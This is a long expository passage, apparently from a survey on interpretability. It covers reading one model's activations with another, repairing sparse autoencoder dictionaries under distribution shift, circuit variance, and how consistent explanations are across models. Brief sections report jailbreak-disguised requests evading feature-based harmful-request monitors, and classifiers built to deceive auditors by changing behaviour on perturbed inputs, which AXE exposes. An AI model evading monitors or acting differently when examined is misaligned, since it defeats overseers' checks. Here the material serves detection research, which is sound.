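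In the Llama comparison, the self-decoder is also twice the size of the cross-decoder. Larger Qwen decoders scored 0.368 (8 billion parameters) and 0.388 (14 billion) on Llama's activations, while Llama scored 0.379 on its own. The researchers did not test whether the 14-billion-parameter decoder's higher score is significant, but it gives no sign that Llama can decode information in its own activations that another capable model cannot learn to decode.

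Qwen may have done so badly at explaining Llama's full activations in the experiments of Li and colleagues because of its setup and the questions it was asked. Their Qwen explainer used a randomly initialised linear map and was trained only on dictionary features. UAV's adapter is more flexible and was trained on hundreds of thousands of full activations. UAV's questions were also about the text that the donor read, so any competent model could answer them given the text, whereas a question about what a feature responds to concerns the target itself. The two results are compatible if the conversion is most of the difficulty in reading another model's activations, while a model's real advantage is in predicting its own behaviour. UAV was not tested on questions about behaviour, or on secrets that a model holds only in its parameters.

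A small shared decoder also saves computation. Training Gemma-3-12B to read its own activations took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass through the first-stage data and 26.5 per pass through the second-stage data. Using Qwen3-4B as the decoder reduced these to 2.7 and 11.6 GPU-hours, while the loss on held-out data rose only from 1.600 to 1.659. The researchers record the donor's activations in advance, so the donor doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

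### What "universal" covers

UAV is "universal" in that its decoder can serve many donors, but it cannot explain a new model without further training. A lender with a new chatbot needs access to the chatbot's internals, and must record its activations on a large set of texts and train an adapter. Each adapter covers only one layer. Adapters for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 7.7 billion parameters in total, nearly as many as Llama itself.

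The decoder is also limited to the kinds of questions it was trained on. In a smaller experiment, a version trained only on classification and gist questions scored 0.143 on questions about facts, compared with 0.361 for a version whose training included such questions. The texts in all these experiments were at most 64 tokens long, much shorter than most conversations with a chatbot.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, reduced the training required to add a new model. They trained a shared space from the activations of four models. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and one out of it. Adding another model requires training only its own pair of adapters, on ordinary text without questions or labels, and about 10,000 text positions were enough for nearly full accuracy. An existing verbalizer can then read the new model's activations through the shared space.

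They tested this with the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier predicted from each description which of nine kinds of text the activation came from. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88.2–94.4% for the four original models and 84.9% for OLMo-2-7B, which was added later. Nearly all of OLMo's drop in accuracy came from film reviews, which the classifier recognised only 6% of the time. A classifier that worked directly in the shared space did not have this problem with OLMo, so the information was present in that space but was lost when the activations were turned into descriptions.

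These linear adapters do not work for every model. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map could match each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model. For four candidates, the map identified the matching text among 4,096 at least 98% of the time. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Yi-1.5-6B, it did so less than 5% of the time, so Kim and colleagues excluded them. UAV's larger adapters worked on Gemma-3-4B and on a bigger Yi model, which suggests that such models can be connected, but with more difficulty. Closely related models may need no adapter, as with most of the lightly fine-tuned models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied.

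As with Patchscopes, the reading model can add its own knowledge, even after a good conversion. Kim and colleagues converted an activation from Llama and inserted it into the middle of Qwen. When Qwen's upper layers then continued a sentence about which AI model was speaking, they produced the name Qwen. This is an extreme case, because only the activation at the last position came from Llama.

UAV's developers caution that its answers are "a representation readout rather than a causal or mechanistic explanation". Even if UAV correctly reports that an activation contains a customer's age, the chatbot may have ignored the age in its reply. To find out whether the age affected the reply, the lender would have to change the activation and see whether the reply changes, as Li and colleagues did to obtain the correct answers to their second kind of question.

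## Features and circuits on new inputs and in other architectures

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal parts, often by changing a part and measuring the effect on the output. Two common products are circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that each carry out one task, and feature dictionaries, such as the sets of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Researchers fit a dictionary on a body of text and search for a circuit with a set of prompts, so either may be valid only for similar inputs.

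A sparse autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. If a feature that responds to complaints has strength 5 and almost all others have strength zero, the explanation is that the network is representing a complaint. On new inputs, the encoder may give the wrong strengths, or the directions may no longer match how the network represents the text.

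### Directions that no longer fit

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the directions along which activations lie in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Suppose each of a chatbot's activations consists of two numbers, and on English messages they all lie along the direction (1, 0). A dictionary trained on those messages needs only that direction. But French messages produce activations along (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary's best approximation of the activation (3, 4) is (3, 0), which loses 16 of the activation's squared length of 25.

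Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but much of their squared length lies along relatively few directions. Lim and colleagues call the space spanned by these directions the active subspace. Their "faithfulness gap" is the distance between the active subspace for new inputs and the main directions of the dictionary:

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

Here Π_new and Π_dict are the matrices that project a vector onto each subspace, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, Δ² is 1.28, and the old dictionary loses half of this, 0.64, as a share of the squared length. The extra loss isn't always half of Δ², but Lim and colleagues prove that it always lies between two fixed multiples of Δ². When they moved the inputs of a small artificial network further from its training data, the gap and the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose together.

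The gap measures how much of an activation's length the dictionary misses. This is not the same as faithfulness, because a direction that accounts for little of that length can still have a large effect on the output.

### Rotating the dictionary and refitting it

To repair a dictionary, Lim and colleagues developed the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE). It needs about 2,000 activations from the new kind of text, without labels, and has two steps:

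1. Find the active subspace of the new activations and rotate the dictionary into it, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. Call the result W₁.
2. Refit the directions to the new activations by minimising

average of ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ₁‖(I − Π_new)W‖² + λ₂‖W − W₁‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises directions that leave the new subspace, and the third penalises directions that move far from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact solutions, so GAE took 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 Small, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining the dictionary. The encoder stays the same, so each feature responds to the same inputs as strongly as before.

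The researchers tested GAE on web pages written after the models' training data, on financial filings and on prompts designed to make models hallucinate. They measured comprehensiveness by removing the most important features instead of words. They also replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. The table gives results for GPT-2 on the hallucination prompts. The dictionary came from a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs a layer's output from its input.

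| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness | Change in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Step 1 only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Step 2 only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Step 1 closes the gap completely, but comprehensiveness falls from 0.74 to 0.44, probably because a rotation moves all the features together. This puts the dictionary in the right subspace but doesn't ensure that each feature's new direction matches what the network does when that feature is active. Step 2 alone leaves about three-quarters of the gap but gives half the total improvement in comprehensiveness. The gap by itself is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, although rotating first does give the refit a better starting point.

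With transcoder dictionaries, GAE had the highest comprehensiveness on all three kinds of text for both GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, though sometimes by a small margin. On recent web pages, GPT-2's score was 1.02 with the original dictionary, 1.48 with a method that trains an additional network on 100 million tokens, and 1.49 with GAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, GAE raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794, so it is unclear how much GAE helps with larger models.

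A repaired feature may also need a new description. Lim and colleagues examined one prompt for which GPT-2 should predict "American". With the original dictionary, the three most important features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities, but with GAE the same features, at the same strengths, favoured nationalities. This is an improvement, but it means that a repair can change a feature's effect on the output while the feature's label stays the same. GAE also never changes the encoder, so it cannot fix a feature that fails to respond to a new input at all.

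### Do features transfer better than plain probes?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports such a failure in a Gemma-2-9B feature described as "mentions of living rooms". The feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The model may well use this feature, but the description was too broad, and English text alone could not have revealed the mistake.

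Kantamneni and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training data, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One was a linear probe, which learns a weight for every number in the activation, and the other learned weights for a small set of dictionary features. The linear probes generally did better. Many researchers had expected features to transfer better, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

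The features performed poorly mainly because they failed to transfer, and only slightly because of accidental patterns. For three of the tasks, the researchers had one language model describe the eight most useful features and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than it had dropped under the shift.

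Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a Gemma chatbot, then tested them on requests from other sources, disguised with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen. The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on new ones. Classifiers using about 20 autoencoder features matched it on familiar requests but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of this gap.

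Another of their measurements suggests why. They trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that hardly mattered for familiar requests but did matter for new ones. An autoencoder that looks almost perfect on familiar data can therefore still leave out information that a monitor needs.

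These comparisons are somewhat unfair to features. Smith and colleagues used features to discover that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this clue before training either kind of classifier. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find similar faults in other datasets, but showed that plain probes could reveal them too.

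A linear probe's result, like a verbalizer's answer, shows what the activations contain but not how the model uses that information. The comparisons test whether dictionaries capture the concepts people want to monitor, and on these tasks the dictionaries often did not.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got more mixed results for a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They chose features and trained probes on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. They then tested the features and probes on four other datasets. Some features did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ.

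In an earlier layer of the model, some features worked well on the celebrity questions and on equations with missing values, but they were not the features that looked best on SQuAD. The dictionary therefore contained useful features that the usual way of choosing features did not find. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

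### New combinations of familiar concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts in natural text, so it is hard to tell whether the encoder, the directions or the choice of features is at fault for a failure. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from known concepts and tested on combinations that never occurred in training. In a simple case, concept 1 appears with concept 2 in training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concept 1 appears with concept 3 only in the test. A detector for concept 1 that had actually learned to look for concept 2 would then fail.

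They also compared two ways to find the feature strengths. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a trained explainer, so it answers in one pass. The older approach, called sparse coding, solves a new problem for every activation:

z = the list that minimises ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

Sparse coding finds the strength of each direction without depending on which concepts usually occur together. When it was given the true directions, a classifier using its output was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 possible concepts, so the task is solvable. But when the researchers gave sparse coding the directions that an autoencoder had learned, it did no better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of those directions were badly wrong.

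The directions are a major problem in both this result and GAE, but the two accounts differ on when the problem begins. Lim and colleagues treat the dictionary as right for its training data and wrong for new data. In the artificial experiments, the directions were wrong from the start, and new combinations revealed the error. If the same is true of language models, rotating a dictionary towards new data would correct only part of the error.

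Barin-Pacela and colleagues had some success in learning better directions. With up to 500 concepts, an older dictionary-learning method reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but with thousands of concepts it also learned poor directions. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8% on eight text classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Those tests used familiar kinds of text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. The explanation for failures on new combinations therefore remains untested on real language models.

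A test's result also depends on which kind of error it counts. A feature that never responds to unfamiliar inputs will raise no false alarms on them, but it will also miss every new example of its concept. The living-room feature, for instance, would pass a test for false alarms in French but fail a test for finding living rooms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against treating a lack of false alarms as evidence of robust detection.

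### One task, several circuits

Circuits depend on the prompts researchers use to find them. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The right answer is "Mary". Researchers disable components one at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so, and keep the components and connections (called edges) that matter for ranking "Mary" above "John".

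Even without any shift, a second search can find a different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses how EAP-IG, a popular method, returns significantly different circuits for different samples of prompts from the same source. The paper measures agreement as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80, the agreement is 80/120, or 0.67. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated the search in vision transformers many times for each class of image. Only 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class, though agreement rose with the number of images.

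A claim that a circuit changed on new inputs needs a comparison with how much it changes on familiar ones. With that caution, there is good evidence that circuits depend on wording. Both *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) report that different sentence templates for the same task produce different circuits. The second paper adds that circuits for indirect object identification fall into families by template.

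Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2024 experiment that tested the indirect object circuit on new versions of the prompts, where the accepted account of the circuit predicted it would fail. The circuit still worked, and the model reused all of the circuit's components and only added some input connections. The accepted explanation of what the components did therefore didn't transfer to the new prompts, even though the list of components did. The experiment also showed that a common way of disabling the rest of the network, replacing activations with their averages, can make a circuit look better than the full model.

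One response is to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this by leaving out components that are sensitive to the choice of data. When the researchers found circuits for the same classes on shifted sets of photographs, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than circuits from standard methods did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely for both. A method that discards unstable components should do well on a test of stability, so the exception is a useful sign of its limits.

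### Two attention designs

Circuits may also differ because the networks have different designs. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared two ways of building attention layers. An attention head compares a "query" from one position in a text with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, and copies a mixture of "values" from the positions whose keys match best. In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

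Venkatesh studied three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction (continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time) and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The main measure was how many heads Venkatesh had to disable, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage to the task:

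| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit in one or two heads, while multi-head attention spreads it over tens to hundreds. The paper's results table supports a weaker claim. Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, needs only two to five heads to identify indirect objects, and two of the Qwen models, which use grouped-query attention, need six for induction. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text gives eight heads but the table gives one. Pythia-160M's circuit of 135 heads includes nearly all of the model's 144, and the model showed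 no measurable ability at induction.

Ablation counts in the two families are also not directly comparable. Qwen's heads share values in groups, so disabling one set of values affects every head in the group. In each Qwen model, the five most important heads for indirect objects all belong to a single group of six or seven. One ablation in Qwen is therefore comparable to disabling six or seven heads in Pythia. Accounting for this removes the apparent difference between the families for indirect objects and could remove it for induction. The difference remains for facts known to all three models, where Pythia-1.4B needed 50 heads and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one group.

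Even that result may not locate a circuit for facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for recalling facts is also the most important for identifying indirect objects, and it is in the first layer. The 7B model likewise depends on a single group in its first layer for both tasks. These heads may do early processing that almost any task requires. If so, disabling them would break factual recall without showing where the model stores or retrieves facts. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no such damage, but a better control would be to disable the first-layer group during an unrelated task.

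### Easy facts, hard facts and six models

The last two columns of the table are relevant to unfamiliar inputs. Facts that all three models in a family know tend to be easier than the full set a larger model knows. Pythia-6.9B needed four heads for its full set and 93 for the easier facts. In Pythia-1.4B, the most important head moved from layer 12 to layer 23. The Qwen circuits stayed the same, and Venkatesh argues that a monitoring tool built on such a circuit would behave more consistently.

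But the two sets of facts overlap much more for Qwen. The shared facts make up 70% to 86% of those each Qwen model can recall, compared with 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B. A circuit will look more stable when most of the test items are the same. The only Pythia model with a similar overlap is Pythia-160M, at 92%, and its circuit required 135 heads in both conditions. The experiment shows that circuits in the larger Pythia models depend on the choice of facts, but it does not show that Qwen's would remain stable under an equally large change of facts.

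With only six models from two families, the study also cannot separate the effect of attention design from the families' other differences. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 had different training data, tokenizers (which divide text into tokens) and training procedures. The factual recall prompts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen. Adding more sizes from the same families would not help, because attention design would still differ only between families. The decisive experiment would be to train matched models that differ only in their attention layers.

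The results are better evidence that size alone does not determine how spread out a circuit is. They also show that a circuit's location can differ greatly between models in the same family. For indirect objects, the most important head is in layer 23 of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in the first layer of both larger Qwen models.

### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Researchers have examined few model designs, so it matters what carries over to others. At the start of 2025, the vast majority of mechanistic research had covered three model families: convolutional networks for images, text models like BERT, and text models like GPT. Some techniques developed on these also work on state-space models, a newer design for processing text, but that does not mean the findings they produced carry over too.

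Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no principles for deciding when a finding about one model should hold for another. A claim such as "head 8 of layer 12 tracks names" cannot transfer as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

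| Respect | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | It works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region in the space of weights or activations |

Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads appear at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token. Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to be general when they are defined in terms of tokens, which every language model processes, and clearly help predict the next token. If so, induction heads may be an unusually favourable example of generality, and findings about more abstract concepts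 may transfer less well.

To test the framework, Trott studied a very simple component, a head that attends to the immediately preceding token. The score for a head is

R = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens after the first

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. If a head gives shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in a four-token sentence, R is 0.8. Trott calculated this for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were nine versions of each size, trained from different random starting points (called seeds), which makes 36 models, and Trott measured each at 16 points in training.

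The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, though they appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised in larger models. The highest score in each model followed a very similar curve over training, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the head formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and agreement on relative depth was low across sizes.

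The shared timing is stronger evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, and most of the 16 measurements came from the first 1,000 steps. The models also had the same training data and basic design. Trott chose them for this similarity, reasoning that if findings did not carry over even here, there would be little hope for harder cases. The study measured where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions, so it does not establish that they performed the same function.

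The disagreement about position is the more useful result for applying an old explanation to a new model. If retraining the same design from another random start can move a head to a different layer, a lender that updates its chatbot cannot assume that its monitor is still attached to the right head. At most, it can expect that some head performs the same function and search for it again.

Automatic circuit discovery could make that search easy. Trott considers the objection that it would remove the need for a theory of generality, but replies that researchers would still need to say how the circuits of different models are alike. Automatic methods can return different circuits for the same model when the sample of prompts changes, so a difference between two models' circuits is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is larger than the variation within each model.

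## Agreement between explanations of different samples and different models

As with circuits, researchers compute other kinds of explanation for separate sets of inputs, or for separate models, and measure how similar the results are. These tests are appealing because nobody has to know the correct explanation in advance.

### One behaviour in two sets of images

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with concepts such as "forest" or "harbour". The method represents each concept as a direction in the model's activations. It can then erase a concept from an image's activation and run the rest of the network to test whether the prediction changes.

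An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. One photograph can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, so the researchers count how often each one recurs across a "behaviour", a set of images that the model treats alike, such as deer it classifies correctly or lakes it misclassifies as pasture.

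To see whether the frequent explanations hold beyond the images that produced them, Canizales and colleagues divide a behaviour's images at random into two sets. They then compare the K most frequent explanations in each:

Generalizability@K = (explanations in both top-K lists) / (explanations in either list)

Suppose these are the top three explanations for deer:

| Rank | First set | Second set |
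|---|---|---|
| 1 | forest | antlers |
| 2 | antlers | forest |
| 3 | grass, fur | grass, field |

For K = 1, the lists have nothing in common, so the score is 0. For K = 2, they contain the same two explanations, so the score is 1. For K = 3, they share two of four distinct explanations, so the score is 0.5. The two explanations in the last row are similar, but the measure treats sets that differ by a single concept as completely different.

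Canizales and colleagues calculated the score for K from 1 to 5 on 12 behaviours of image classifiers. In most cases the most frequent explanations were stable across the two sets, for both mistakes and correct predictions. Longer explanations scored lower, as the example suggests. One combination of algorithms did consistently well, perhaps partly because it searched only for explanations of one or two concepts.

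The researchers argue that so much overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, because there are thousands of possible explanations. When they mixed several behaviours together, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images, so the explanations are fairly specific to the behaviour they came from.

However, both sets come from the same distribution, so the images in the second set are new only in the sense that held-back data is new. If nearly every deer in the collection stands in a forest, "forest" will appear near the top of both lists, and the score will not measure how well the explanation applies to deer in snow. A test of novelty would take the second set from a different source and compare the resulting score with the score for two random halves of the original collection.

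The method can also make the same errors on both sets. Canizales and colleagues find their concept directions with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and use linear maps to translate between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. The maps worked poorly for one classifier, VGG19. In one check, translating activations into CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything, reduced the measured strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. Such a distortion affects both halves of the images alike, so it may not lower the overlap.

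Some widely shared explanations were also strange. When CLIP itself classified satellite pictures of annual crops, the five explanations that covered the most images included "fairy" and "coal". The model may have learned an odd association, or the method may have attached the wrong word to a direction. Finding "fairy" again in another random half of the pictures would not show which of these had happened.

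### Comparing explanations of different models

Consistency is how similar the explanations of different models are when the models make similar predictions. *Properties of Explanations* gives the example of a support vector machine and a linear regression trained on the same task and explained with the same method. Stability instead compares explanations of similar inputs to a single model.

The German AI research centre DFKI describes several cross-model tests in VXAI, its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. Most involve training additional models on the same data and task. Some of the tests concern counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. For example, if a lender's model refuses an application with an income of 30,000 but would accept it with an income of 35,000, the application with the higher income is a counterfactual.

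| What the test compares | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Explanations of one input from different models | The explanations are similar |
| An explanation of one model with the behaviour of another | Altering the highlighted features also affects the second model |
| A counterfactual on two models | It changes the prediction of both |
| A counterfactual on slightly altered copies of one model | It still works on every copy |

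A variant of the third test trains a separate model for each class. The counterfactual should strongly affect only the models for the original class and the intended new class.

These tests are meant to separate general patterns from the peculiarities of one model. An image classifier may switch its answer from one kind of object to another after a change to the image too small for anyone to notice. A counterfactual explanation based on that change is accurate about the classifier, but it doesn't show how the two kinds of object differ, and the same change may well not affect a second classifier's answer.

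Applicants also have a practical reason to prefer counterfactuals that work on several models. Advice to raise one's income to 35,000 is of little use if the lender retrains its model next month and the new model requires 38,000. But the advice still correctly explained the old model. The tests measure how widely an explanation applies, which is different from faithfulness.

DFKI similarly warns that different architectures may learn different but valid reasons for the same predictions, so neither high nor low agreement always reflects the quality of an explanation.

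### The Rashomon effect

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon effect as the existence of many different models that perform well on the same dataset. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The paper argues that the effect is everywhere and that most researchers miss it because they don't look for it.

Suppose that in a lender's records, people with heavy debts have nearly always missed payments too. One model refuses applicants with heavy debts, and another refuses those who have missed payments. The two models are equally accurate and nearly always agree, but faithful explanations of their decisions must differ. A method that gave debt as the reason for both models' refusals would be consistent but wrong about the second model.

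What a consistency score means therefore depends on how the models work:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models use the same features in the same way | Both may be faithful | At least one is wrong |
| Models use different features | At least one is wrong | Both may be faithful |

The score measures whether the explanations agree, but not whether the models work the same way. Determining that requires independent evidence about the models, which is easiest to get when researchers have built in the difference. In the sunglasses experiment, for example, the two models' explanations should not have agreed, because the copy relied on a white circle.

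Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a criterion that covers both rows. An explanation method should give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct models. If D is the distance between two models f and f′, and d is the distance between their explanations E(f) and E(f′), this means roughly:

- if D(f, f′) is small, then d(E(f), E(f′)) is small
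- if D(f, f′) is large, then d(E(f), E(f′)) is large

The second condition guards against spurious agreement. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which many kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a method that gives it the same heatmap as a trained network is probably showing something other than what the trained network learned.

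The difficulty is how to measure D. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the models' outputs will usually be enough, though they allow that some cases may need a measure that accounts for architecture. But the two lending models have almost identical outputs, so under an output-based measure the first condition would require their explanations to be similar, when faithful explanations of them must differ. The criterion is sound only if D reflects how the models reach their outputs, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

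Whether disagreement matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that the Rashomon effect can be good or bad, depending on how much we want explanations to capture real patterns. An economist studying why people default on loans should be wary of a pattern that appears in only one of many equally good models, but an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about the model that refused them, however unusual it is.

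Hancox-Li adds that non-robust explanations can create a moral hazard in some contexts. For example, a lender choosing among a hundred equally accurate models could use the one whose explanations look best to a regulator.

### Scoring explanations of disguised models

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that a good test of explanations should bring out the differences between such models. Many existing tests cannot. For linear models, a common approach treats the weights as the correct explanation but compares only the order and signs of the features. Take two models that make similar predictions:

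m = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂

m′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂

Any explanation that gives both features positive shares (0.9 and 0.1, for example), with the larger share going to x₁, gets the maximum score for both models. A method therefore scores no higher for showing that x₁ matters relatively more in m than in m′.

The researchers' alternative is AXE, which they had introduced in their earlier paper. For an explanation that ranks debt first, it works as follows:

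1. Find the past applicants whose debts are closest to this applicant's, ignoring everything else about them.
2. Take a majority vote of the model's decisions on those applicants.
3. Check whether the vote matches the model's decision on this applicant.

The score is the proportion of matches over all applicants, each with their own explanation.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to deceive an auditor. On real cases, these models base their decisions on a protected characteristic (race or gender). On the unrealistic copies that LIME or SHAP creates, they switch to one or two harmless features, so the explanation names one of those instead. The researchers wrote correct and false explanations by hand and checked whether each of three scores was higher for the correct ones. They ran ten tests on three datasets about credit and crime.

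| Score | What it measures | Failures in ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | How much the output changes when the important features change | 3 |
| PGU | How little the output changes when the unimportant features change | 7 |
| AXE | How well the important features predict the output on real cases | 0 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. PGI and PGU are vulnerable because, like LIME and SHAP, they alter the inputs, which can trigger the disguise.

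This is good evidence that AXE can expose this kind of deception, at least when a model relies on a single feature. But every disguised model used the protected characteristic on real cases, so the result doesn't show that AXE can distinguish models that make predictions for different reasons.

As with the duplicated income column, AXE cannot distinguish two models that make the same prediction for everyone in the data. Rawal and colleagues claim only that it can distinguish models whose predictions differ.

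Explanations that lead to different predictions can still have similar scores. Suppose heavy debt and missed payments coincide for 95% of applicants, and the model rejects everyone with heavy debt. Explanations that name debt score 1, while those that name missed payments score about 0.95.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Large reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. People often read this text as an explanation of the answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer.

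They used five open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the tests used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. The procedure was:

1. One model writes its reasoning about a question.
2. Another language model, o4-mini, deletes every sentence that states the answer and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. Each of the five models receives the question with this text in place of its own reasoning, and answers.

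Agreement is the share of model pairs that give the same answer. Five models make ten pairs. If three models answer 62 and two answer 70, three pairs agree on 62 and one pair agrees on 70, so agreement is 40%.

Pal and colleagues also built a combined chain of thought to make the text less dependent on any one model. Two models each generate three short continuations, a third model picks the one it scores as most likely, and the process repeats until the reasoning is complete.

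Shared reasoning raised agreement between models on MedCalc-Bench from 25% to 66%. A single model that answered the same question twice, once with its most likely wording and once with some randomness, gave the same answer only about 20% to 50% of the time. Different models given the same reasoning can therefore agree more often than one model does when it reasons afresh.

The effect was smaller on a second set of tasks, in which the models had to infer an instruction from five examples. Agreement there rose from 54% to 62%.

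Reasoning can still determine the answer after stated answers are removed. For example, reasoning about a medical calculation may name the formula and list the patient's values, leaving the reader only some arithmetic. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With reasoning from GPT-OSS, one of the five models, average accuracy fell only from 41% to 39% after the deletions. Only the smallest model's accuracy dropped much, from 39% to 26%. The high agreement may therefore partly show that most of the models can finish a calculation that another model has set up.

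### Agreement on wrong answers

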